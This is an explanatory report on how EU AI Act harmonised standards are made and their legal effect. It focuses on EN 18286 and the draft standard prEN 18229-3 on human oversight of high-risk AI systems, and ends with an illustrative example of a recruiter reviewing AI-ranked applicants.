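# How dominant AI developers shape the technical meaning of human oversight, interruptibility and logging in standards bodies

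## How AI standards are made and why the EU AI Act relies on them

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. People must be able to oversee and stop such a system, and it must automatically record events while it operates. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the practical detail to technical standards. Committees of experts in private organisations write these standards, and companies that the Act regulates send experts to those committees. Critics worry that the largest AI developers can use that position to decide the practical meaning of human oversight, logging, and interruptibility (a person can halt the system,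 and it comes to rest in a safe state).

Under the Act, a provider is anyone who places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, and a deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority. If a software firm sells a hiring tool to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A provider need not sell the system. The draft standard reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a company that puts a system into service by developing it in-house and deploying it internally.

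A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, among them hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, with an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product for which other EU rules require a third-party assessment, as they do for many medical devices. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) tightened the meaning of "safety component". Under the regulation, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. The provider determines the intended purpose, and a feature that only adds convenience or improves performance does not have a safety purpose.

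### Aims in the law, detail in the standard

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on how to make, test or describe something. For example, EU law says that toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, must be too large to swallow or inhale. The European standard EN 71-1 turns that requirement into a test. An inspector puts the toy or part into a cylinder a little under 32 millimetres wide, and the toy fails if either one fits completely inside. The people who chose the cylinder's width decided, in practice, which toys parents can buy for children under three.

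Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to write such measurements into the law itself. National governments had to agree on them unanimously, and a single directive could take many years. In May 1985 the Council adopted a "new approach", under which legislators would set only "essential requirements", such as that a toy must not choke a child, and leave the technical detail to the European standards bodies. The standards stayed voluntary, but to encourage their use, the law presumes that a product built to an officially recognised standard meets the requirements that standard covers. The EU revised the scheme in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework, which includes the AI Act.

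AI fits this method poorly because the aims are much harder to measure than the size of a toy. In *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), its formal order for the AI standards, the European Commission asks for standards that reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, with "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. The drafters have little to copy from. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides by the drafting committee's secretary, describes the standards as highly complex and the first of their kind.

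### The European and international committees

The EU recognises three standards bodies. CEN covers most fields, CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and ETSI covers telecommunications and plays a small part here. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. Seven of these countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, are outside the EU. Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, every member must make it a national standard without changing it.

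In June 2021 the two organisations set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, with the Danish standards body as its secretariat. Experts apply to join through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. The committee divides its drafting among working groups, and the one for "foundational and societal aspects" covers logging, transparency and human oversight. European Commission officials attend as counsellors and observers but, according to the Commission's public guidance, do not take part in the drafting.

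ISO and IEC are the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, and their joint subcommittee on AI is SC 42. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in progress in July 2026, while JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 in progress.

Drafts move between the international and European levels under cooperation agreements such as the Vienna agreement between ISO and CEN. JTC 21 can adopt an international standard whole, refer to it in a text of its own, or develop a single text in parallel with SC 42. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which covers JTC 21's work, reports that the committees chose parallel development for ISO/IEC 24970 on the logging of AI systems, with SC 42 in the lead. A company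 can therefore influence a European logging standard through, for example, the American delegation to SC 42, without joining a European committee.

The Commission prefers international standards in principle, but its request allows them as a basis for AI Act standards only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions and the Union's values. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work, did not qualify. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a new standard. CEN and CENELEC still put ISO/IEC 42001 forward for adoption as a European standard, but it is not meant to support the AI Act.

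### From request to citation: the case of EN 18286

EN 18286, on quality management for providers, is the new standard that the Commission wanted in place of ISO/IEC 42001. It is the first AI Act standard to have gone through every stage, so its history shows how the procedure works.

The process began on 22 May 2023, when the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request covering ten subjects, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies may refuse such requests, but they accepted this one. The Act was still a proposal, so the Commission had to describe requirements that the legislature could still change. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that kept the ten subjects, aligned the requirements with the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. The committee missed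 that deadline too. However, its secretary's slides from September 2025 give the new deadline as August 2026.

A working group drafts the text of a standard. Members send comments, the project editor proposes an answer to each, and anyone who is dissatisfied can request reconsideration, which the group discusses. These rounds can be quick. For the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, the editor's answers went out in December 2025, members had until 4 January to object, and the group dealt with the objections on 7 and 9 January. The group's final text went to the Commission before the next stage. Drafts are confidential during this process, and outsiders mostly learn of them from summaries like ETUC's.

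The draft then goes to public enquiry, in which the national members vote on it and collect comments. Anyone in a member country may comment, even without belonging to the national standards body, according to the December issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The enquiry on EN 18286 closed at the end of January 2026. Approval depends on both the number of members voting in favour and the populations of their countries, and the draft failed on both. It drew 1,288 comments. The editor proposed a resolution for each, and the group set aside five days in London in early March for the disputed ones.

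The revised text then went to a formal vote, in which members accept or reject it without changes. They approved it in a vote that closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. A published standard gains special status under the Act only after the Commission assesses whether it does what the law requires and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. This last step, known as citation, triggers the presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026, by Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The whole process took almost three years and five months.

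### The shortcut of October 2025

The other AI Act standards may go through a shorter process. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, adopted an exceptional package of measures at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, JTC 21 skips the formal vote and the standard goes to publication. The committee considers comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it starts to prepare straight after publication.

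The boards also asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups receive those drafts for information and final comments before the enquiry. A few weeks earlier, on 30 September, the CEN-CENELEC technical board had put off registering new projects not directly linked to the AI Act request (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, November 2025).

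Losing the round of revision between enquiry and vote matters more than losing the vote itself, since by the vote members can only say yes or no. The enquiry is the main chance for people outside the working group to get a sentence changed, but under the shortcut, a successful enquiry means that the sentence stays in the first edition. EN 18286 avoided this only because too few countries voted for it at enquiry in January 2026. Otherwise, its 1,288 comments would have been left to the second edition.

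The measure gives the people who write the enquiry draft more say over the first edition than the normal procedure would, and a provider can rely on that edition as soon as the Commission cites it. CEN and CENELEC correctly point out that the measure is temporary, that the working groups still see each draft and that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

### Where the ten subjects stand

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as finished and all the other standards as still in development. The table adds more specific stages from ETUC in February 2026 and draft numbers from Portail Qualité in July, and its risk management entry comes from DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

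| Subject in the request | Main standard or draft | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft issued, June 2026 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development; due at the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
| Record keeping through logging | prEN 18229-1 and prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | In development; enquiry on the ISO/IEC text ended 10 February 2026 |
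| Transparency and information for users | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | Joint draft with robustness, and prEN 18281 on computer vision | In development; joint draft due at the Commission in February 2026, before enquiry |
| Robustness | Joint draft with accuracy | In development, as above |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
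| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

DIN now marks its edition of the risk management draft as withdrawn. In February 2026, the first part of prEN 18229 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. By July, logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part, so the "18229-2" cited in an older document covers a different subject from today's "18229-2".

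None of the ten subjects is specifically about general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT or Claude. The Act has a separate chapter for those models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for it. The Act instead points their developers to a voluntary code of practice. The standards on oversight and logging affect these developers directly when they provide a high-risk system, and less directly when another company builds one on their model.

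### Late standards and the postponed dates

Under the original Act, the rules for the uses in Annex III were to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. No standard had been cited by the summer of 2026, so anyone who had planned to rely on standards could not comfortably meet the first date. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date. It postponed the rules for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

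In the recitals, which give the reasons for a regulation, the European Parliament and Council list the late standards first among the causes of the delay. They also name the lack of common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself) and of other guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities. Companies that would have had to comply in 2026 gained sixteen months, partly because a committee on which companies sit had not finished its work. This is not evidence that anyone stalled on purpose. The secretary's slides give more ordinary explanations: the subject is new, consensus among many interests takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before.

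The original timetable was also very optimistic. The Commission had allowed 23 months for the AI standards, but the Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average time for setting a standard in the EU at six years, which the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut to four. The new application dates do not depend on whether the remaining standards are ready. The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first of those dates, so the Commission will have to extend or replace it if the committee needs longer.

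## What following a harmonised standard gives a company in law

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider gains a presumption of conformity if its system conforms to all or part of a harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal. Authorities must then start from the assumption that the system meets the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, a page in the non-profit group's online edition of the Act, gives the text as amended in July 2026.

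Section 2 consists of Articles 8 to 15, including Article 12 on logging and Article 14 on human oversight. A provider can therefore gain a presumption of conformity with either article by following a standard that covers it, once the Commission has cited that standard. Article 40 also provides for this presumption for general-purpose AI models, if standards for them are published.

The presumption begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. A company that adopted EN 18286 on the day CEN-CENELEC announced the standard had no presumption for eleven weeks, until the Commission cited it in October. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), warns that the presumption lasts only as long as the reference stays on the Official Journal's list, and that users should check the list frequently. For now the presumption makes little difference, because the duties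 on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### How an authority can rebut the presumption

Suppose a firm sells a credit-scoring system, and the Commission has cited a standard on human oversight under which a bank employee must be able to halt the scoring with a single control. (No such standard exists yet.) If an authority asks the firm to show that the system meets Article 14, it is initially enough for the firm to hand over test records showing that the control works as the standard prescribes.

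The authority now has to prove a fault. It might show that the control does not work as the records suggest, or that the standard does not cover the disputed part of Article 14. It might also accept that the firm followed the standard but argue that the system still breaches Article 14, for example because employees cannot tell when to use the control. This is the hardest case to make because it means arguing that a text the Commission approved falls short of the law.

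A firm that does not follow the standard bears the burden of proof from the start. Under Article 16 of the Act, a provider must demonstrate on request that its system meets the Section 2 requirements. The firm would have to argue from the general words of Article 14 that its design is good enough.

The European Commission, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, said that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". That is stronger than the wording of Article 40, which creates a presumption of conformity, and other parts of the Act allow that presumption to fail. A national authority that finds a risky system in breach must state whether a shortcoming in a harmonised standard caused the breach. It can also order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. A member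 state or the European Parliament can challenge a harmonised standard through a formal objection.

For many products of the largest developers, the relevant authority will be the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under the amendments in the July regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises a system when the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that include AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. The AI Office would, for example, supervise a hiring tool that Google built on its own Gemini model. The AI Office also helps the Commission assess draft standards before citation, so to rebut the presumption it might have to argue that a standard it had helped to approve was inadequate. It could be reluctant to do that, although it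 would know the standard's weak points better than most national authorities.

### Certificates, CE marks and ISO/IEC 42001

Companies often show that they follow a standard by buying a certificate from an auditor. BSI, the British national standards body, also runs a certification business. In slides for a July 2026 webinar, it called EN 18286 certification "one potential avenue for presumed conformity" (BSI, 2026). That is only loosely true, because Article 40 attaches the presumption to conformity with the standard and does not mention a certificate. A provider can therefore have the presumption without being certified, and loses it if it stops following the standard, even if it still holds a certificate. The certificate is evidence of conformity, but an authority can still check whether the provider follows the standard.

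Whether or not the provider of a high-risk system used a harmonised standard, it must draw up a declaration that the system complies with the Act and put the CE mark on the system, its packaging or its documents. The provider takes responsibility for compliance by signing the declaration. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the mark whether the provider followed a standard or whether anyone outside the company checked the system.

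A company can also follow a standard that the Commission has not cited, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on the management of AI. It may offer this as evidence that it takes care, but no authority has to presume conformity from it. Some of the work can be reused for EN 18286, whose draft includes a table matching the clauses of the two standards. They differ in purpose, though. In EN 18286, "quality" means fulfilling the regulatory requirements of the AI Act, and the draft contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, where quality includes meeting customers' expectations.

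### Annex ZA and the limits of EN 18286

The presumption extends only as far as the standard's coverage, which harmonised standards set out in an annex, called Annex ZA in EN 18286. A table there lists the articles of the law in one column, the corresponding clauses of the standard in the next, and remarks in a third. A company that follows the listed clauses gets the presumption for the articles beside them, "within the limits of the scope of this standard".

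To get the presumption of conformity, a company has to meet only the standard's normative clauses, meaning those that set requirements. Drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. In the enquiry draft of EN 18286, the provider "shall" keep records of its reviews of the quality system, but it "can" set up a channel through which staff report concerns about an AI system, so a company without such a channel still conforms. The draft's advice on consulting people whose rights a system may affect is in an informative annex and uses "should" throughout, so a company can ignore it and keep the presumption. An expert who gets "shall" changed to "should" in a clause therefore removes a duty, even if the rest of the clause stays the same.

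The table below compares the draft's Annex ZA with the Act. The committee revised the standard after the failed enquiry, so the edition that the Commission cited may differ from the draft in detail. For example, the scope listed at iTeh Standards no longer mentions "improvement" of the quality management system.

| Provision of the Act | Subject | Draft Annex ZA of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management | No entry |
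| Article 10 | Data and data governance | No entry |
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Drawing up technical documentation | Clause 8.7.1 |
| Article 12 | Logging | No entry |
| Article 13 | Transparency towards deployers | No entry |
| Article 14 | Human oversight | No entry |
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No entry |
| Article 17(1) | Quality management system | Clauses in chapters 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 |
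| Article 17(2) | Adjusting the system to the provider's size | "Not covered" |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after the system is on the market | Clause 9.4 |

A provider that fully follows EN 18286 therefore gains no presumption of conformity on human oversight or logging. Article 17 requires the quality system to include risk management, but the draft gives a presumption on that point only if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9, which EN 18286 does not cover.

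According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the standard "also addresses measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality, and cybersecurity". It does so only by requiring a provider to have a strategy for meeting each of the Act's essential requirements, among which the draft names record-keeping and human oversight. Other standards, which the Commission has yet to cite, are left to specify how quickly a system must stop, who must be able to stop it and what the log must contain.

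It is also unclear whether the presumption applies to everything the standard does cover. Article 40 ties the presumption for high-risk systems to Section 2, but Article 17 is in Section 3. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. On a literal reading, the first sentence of Article 11(1) is the only entry in the draft's table that qualifies. The July amendments left the main rule unchanged. They added a paragraph to Article 40 that mentions a presumption for both sections, but it concerns future standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and other product laws.

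The gap may not matter much in practice. The Commission asked for a standard on Article 17 and cited the result, EN 18286, so an authority would struggle to persuade a court that a company following it had an inadequate quality system. A lawyer could still make the argument, though, and the gap is an odd weakness in the first standard cited under the Act.

### When a provider may assess itself

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, someone must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. The provider either does this alone or involves a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out which route applies, but it still shows the third paragraph as it was before the July amendments.

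| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Effect of using harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body | Full use lets the provider choose |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider | None on the route |
| AI in regulated products | Depends on the law for that product | Can keep self-assessment open where that law offers it |

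A provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people from their faces, may choose to assess the system itself if it has applied the harmonised standards. It must go to a notified body if it has applied only part of a standard or none of it, or if neither standards nor common specifications exist. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body is needed only for the restricted part. When the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. If the rules applied today, every provider of a biometric system would need an outside assessment, because EN 18286 alone does not cover what Section 2 requires.

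For the remaining uses in Annex III, the provider assesses itself, whether or not it has followed a harmonised standard. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements of Section 2. It also checks that the development process matches the documentation. The Commission can move these uses to outside assessment by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but for now nobody else has to assess a hiring tool before it goes on sale. A company would use a standard on human oversight to judge its own system, and no outside assessor would be there to object if the standard were lenient.

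Some EU product laws, such as toy law, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of Section 2. The article does not oblige a manufacturer to choose outside assessment just because its product contains high-risk AI, but the law for that product may.

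These sentences seem to conflict. A recital by the European Parliament and Council suggests how to reconcile them. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards, but must use them to meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those of the product law. Including AI in a product therefore does not in itself force the manufacturer to use a notified body. However, the manufacturer cannot avoid outside assessment this way until cited standards or common specifications cover all of Section 2, including human oversight and logging.

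### Standards as part of EU law

The Court of Justice of the EU has twice had to decide what kind of text a harmonised standard is. In the first case, *James Elliott Construction*, an Irish builder had bought crushed rock to go under the floors of a building in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite and swelled, which damaged the building. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret EN 13242, the European standard for such material. The Court of Justice first had to decide whether it could interpret a document written by a private body.

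In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could interpret harmonised standards, because a standard whose reference is in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It reasoned that although a private organisation writes the standard, the Commission starts, manages and monitors the process, and the standard has legal effects only after the Commission publishes its reference. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it accepts the duty of "detailed monitoring" that the judgment describes. It listed several changes made after the ruling, including new guidance for the officials who check standards and its handbook on standardisation, though the edition of the handbook it cites dates from 2015, before the judgment. The Commission also moved citations of standards from the Official Journal's series for notices to its series for legislation.

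The Court also held that the presumption attached to the rock standard did not bind an Irish court deciding, under the national law on the sale of goods, whether the rock was fit for its purpose. By the same logic, a company that follows an AI standard can rely on that against a regulator who invokes the AI Act, but can still face claims for damages. The draft of EN 18286 also warns that other EU legislation may apply to the same products. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It likewise leaves the courts to judge whether a product is defective, with compliance with safety rules as one of several factors.

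In *Public.Resource.Org*, decided on 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, since they are part of EU law and people must be able to find out what the law is. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toys. The Commission refused on grounds of copyright, and the EU's General Court agreed with it. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. In an October 2024 decision on medical device standards, the European Commission (2024) acknowledged that harmonised standards may be subject to requests under the EU's rules on access to documents.

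The ruling did not make standards free to download. iTeh Standards sells EN 18286 as a PDF, and anyone who does not want to pay must ask the Commission for a copy. The case was about finished standards, so it does not settle whether the public may see drafts or the minutes of the groups that write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, relied on both judgments in the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. It argued that if standards are law, the Commission must ensure that they are written in an open and balanced way. The Commission replied that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity and that it has no power over the technical content of a standard that meets the legal conditions. Neither judgment clearly settles which position is right.

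### How voluntary the standard is in practice

Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, though critics often argue that they are binding in practice. According to the draft of EN 18286, a provider may show that it meets each essential requirement through cited standards, common specifications, other standards, its own technical solutions or a mixture of these. As an example of a provider's own solution, the draft describes a maker of AI fall detectors that develops its own specification after an in-depth study of the risks. The draft also notes that the legislators wrote the essential requirements in a way that "supports conformity assessment, even in the absence of harmonized standards".

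A company that does not follow a harmonised standard has more work to do, however. Under Article 17, a provider that does not apply the relevant harmonised standards in full must set out how else it will ensure compliance. Under Annex IV, its technical documentation must describe in detail the solutions it has adopted to meet the requirements of Section 2. For human oversight, the company would have to work out what Article 14 requires of its particular system and explain why its controls achieve that, with evidence that would still satisfy an authority years later. A company that follows a cited standard can skip working out what Article 14 requires, because the standards committee has already done so.

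The Court of Justice observed in *Public.Resource.Org* that companies may find it difficult, or even impossible, to use a procedure other than following a harmonised standard, such as an individual expert report, because of the administrative obstacles and extra cost. The European Parliament and Council evidently agreed in the case of AI. When they postponed the law, they noted that the late standards had helped to make the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". The standards' lateness would have mattered far less if companies could easily manage without them.

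In practice, harmonised standards bind providers of some systems much more than others. A facial recognition provider that ignores them loses the right to assess its own system, and must pay a notified body to assess it and wait for the result. A toy maker that ignores them may lose that right too. A provider of hiring software assesses its own system either way, so ignoring the standards adds no fee or delay before launch. But it can't be sure that an authority will later accept its reasoning, and if the authority doesn't, it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company).

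That uncertainty weighs more on small firms. A large developer can pay lawyers and engineers to build its own case for compliance and reuse the work across many products, whereas a start-up with one product and no legal department will probably follow the standard, whatever it contains. Large developers are not entirely free to depart from the standard either. Under Article 8, a system must meet the requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and an authority looking for evidence of this is likely to turn to the cited standard. A developer that chose a different way of stopping its system should therefore expect to explain why its method is at least as good.

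## Human oversight: what the law requires and what a standard must decide

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them, but does not define the word. It lists what an overseer must be able to do and gives no figure for how many errors that person should catch, how long a review should take or how much training is enough. The people drafting the standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, can settle these points or leave them to each provider.

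### Article 14 clause by clause

The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 14, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the full text. Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, with suitable interface tools, so testing before launch is not a substitute. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a provider could easily foresee a recruiter accepting every ranking without reading the applications.

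Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Since the Act allows "either one or both", a provider could arguably put most of the work on the deployer.

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each leaves something for a standard to decide.

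| What the overseer must be able to do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Which anomalies the system must report, and how soon |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Whether anyone must check that awareness changes decisions |
| Interpret the output correctly | How much explanation is enough, and for whom |
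| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether an override may cost the overseer extra time or need a manager's approval |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | How quickly, and what counts as safe |

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users. A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to operate the system. The drafters therefore have to decide what "separately" means. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer before giving their own, the second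 check is much less useful.

Article 26, which the European Commission also reproduces, separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 is outside Section 2 of the Act, so an employer that deploys a system and follows a standard on human oversight gains no presumption that its own staffing is adequate. The standard affects the employer mainly through the instructions for use. Article 13, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in those instructions, which the employer must follow.

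The Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), legal scholars at Oxford and Hagen, argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. An authority can check that a warning appears on the screen, but it can't easily check whether anyone is aware of the bias.

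### Monitoring, control, explainability and governance

Human oversight is easily confused with several related ideas, and a drafter who uses the wrong one can weaken the requirement. ISO/IEC's draft guidance, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), uses "human oversight" to mean human control and monitoring of AI systems. That is close to the Act's meaning, but Article 14 adds a purpose (protecting health, safety and rights) and the word "effectively".

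An employee who sees every output on a dashboard but has no power to change any of them is monitoring the system without overseeing it in the Act's sense. Control is the power to intervene. ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, calls a system controllable if a human "or another external agent" can intervene in its functioning. A second program that shuts down the first would satisfy that definition. Under Article 14, such a program could help the overseer, but the overseer must be a natural person.

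Explainability, in the same vocabulary, means a system can express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand. This helps an overseer interpret an output, which is one of the five abilities, but a system still fails Article 14 if nobody can reverse its decisions, however well they are explained.

Corporate governance standards are further from what the Act requires. ISO/IEC 38507, as quoted by the compliance software firm Unified Compliance, advises an organisation's governing body to ensure that oversight arrangements exist and suit the risks of its use of AI. A board could follow that advice without anyone looking at the system's outputs. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief the Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote shortly after the Act's adoption, notes a similar mismatch across international AI standards, which tend to protect the objectives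 of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the individuals whom the system affects.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) classes oversight as a role "on the loop", in which the overseer can step in but is not a necessary link in each decision. People also equate oversight with a "human in the loop", who must act before any decision goes through. The paper usefully warns that a human in the loop who merely rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight. But its classification doesn't fit all of Article 14. The two people who confirm a face match are necessary links, and the clause on automation bias especially concerns systems that advise a human decision-maker.

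### What is public of prEN 18229-3

In March 2026 one part of prEN 18229 still covered both human oversight and transparency, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from ISS, the Serbian standards body. DIN published a separate draft on human oversight on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. If the national members approved the draft at that enquiry, then under the October 2025 shortcut it will be published without another round of revision.

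Only the draft's scope and a detailed table of contents are free. Anyone who wants to know what its clauses require has to buy it from DIN, for €105.20 or more, or read it through a national standards body during the enquiry. Earlier versions and the working group's discussions are confidential. According to the scope on BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the document contains requirements as well as guidance, applies across sectors and is primarily for providers, not deployers.

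The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) ties oversight to risk management. The provider first identifies risk scenarios. Later clauses cover a "reaction timeframe", choosing and documenting measures, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overload. The measures fall into three categories: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening when an alert goes off, and monitoring continuously.

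Further clauses set conditions for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on the remaining risk. If those limits are strict, they could close the gap in paragraph 3 and stop a provider from handing over a dangerous system with little more than instructions. For biometric systems, other clauses cover preventing unreviewed identifications and keeping reviewers independent of each other, since the word "separately" leaves open whether they must be.

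The draft also has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", the most promising heading in the document because a test could show whether overseers catch errors. But the whole clause fits on page 21 alongside parts of three other clauses, so it can hardly contain a full test method. The list of contents doesn't show whether the test is required ("shall") or recommended ("should"), who takes part in it, or whether the provider has to reach a particular result.

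The international guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, is also for sale as a draft, from €74.40. It was out for ballot until February 2026, and Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July. It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier specification on the controllability of AI systems. It could influence how engineers understand oversight, but as guidance it can't give a provider the presumption of conformity.

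Until the European standard is cited, providers must rely on Article 14 itself and on unofficial or non-binding guidance, such as the paragraph-by-paragraph guide to the article from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency.

### A recruiter with 400 applicants a day

Suppose a company uses a tool that ranks job applicants and recommends whom to interview. One recruiter reviews 400 ranked applicants a day. With seven working hours, she has 63 seconds for each. Assume that on a typical day the tool gets 20 of the 400 wrong by ranking a suitable person too low for an interview. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

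A process requirement obliges the provider to take certain steps. It might read, "The system shall display the main reasons for each ranking, allow the recruiter to change it, and be supplied with training material on automation bias." A tool with all of these features conforms, even if the recruiter skims the low-ranked files and corrects only two of the 20 wrong rankings. A stricter version, requiring her to open and confirm every file, adds 400 clicks to her day and may not change the result.

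An outcome requirement sets a measurable result, such as "In a test under working conditions, reviewers shall correct at least 80% of the tool's errors." The recruiter would have to find 16 of the 20 errors, but she finds two, or 10%, so the system fails.

To pass, the company could give her more time. If careful reading takes four minutes per file, 400 files need nearly 27 hours, or four recruiters instead of one. The provider could instead change the tool to mark the 100 most doubtful cases for careful reading, which would take one recruiter less than seven hours. But if only 12 of the 20 errors are among those 100 cases, even perfect reading catches only 60% of the errors. The provider would then have to improve how the tool identifies doubtful cases, a problem the process requirement would not have revealed.

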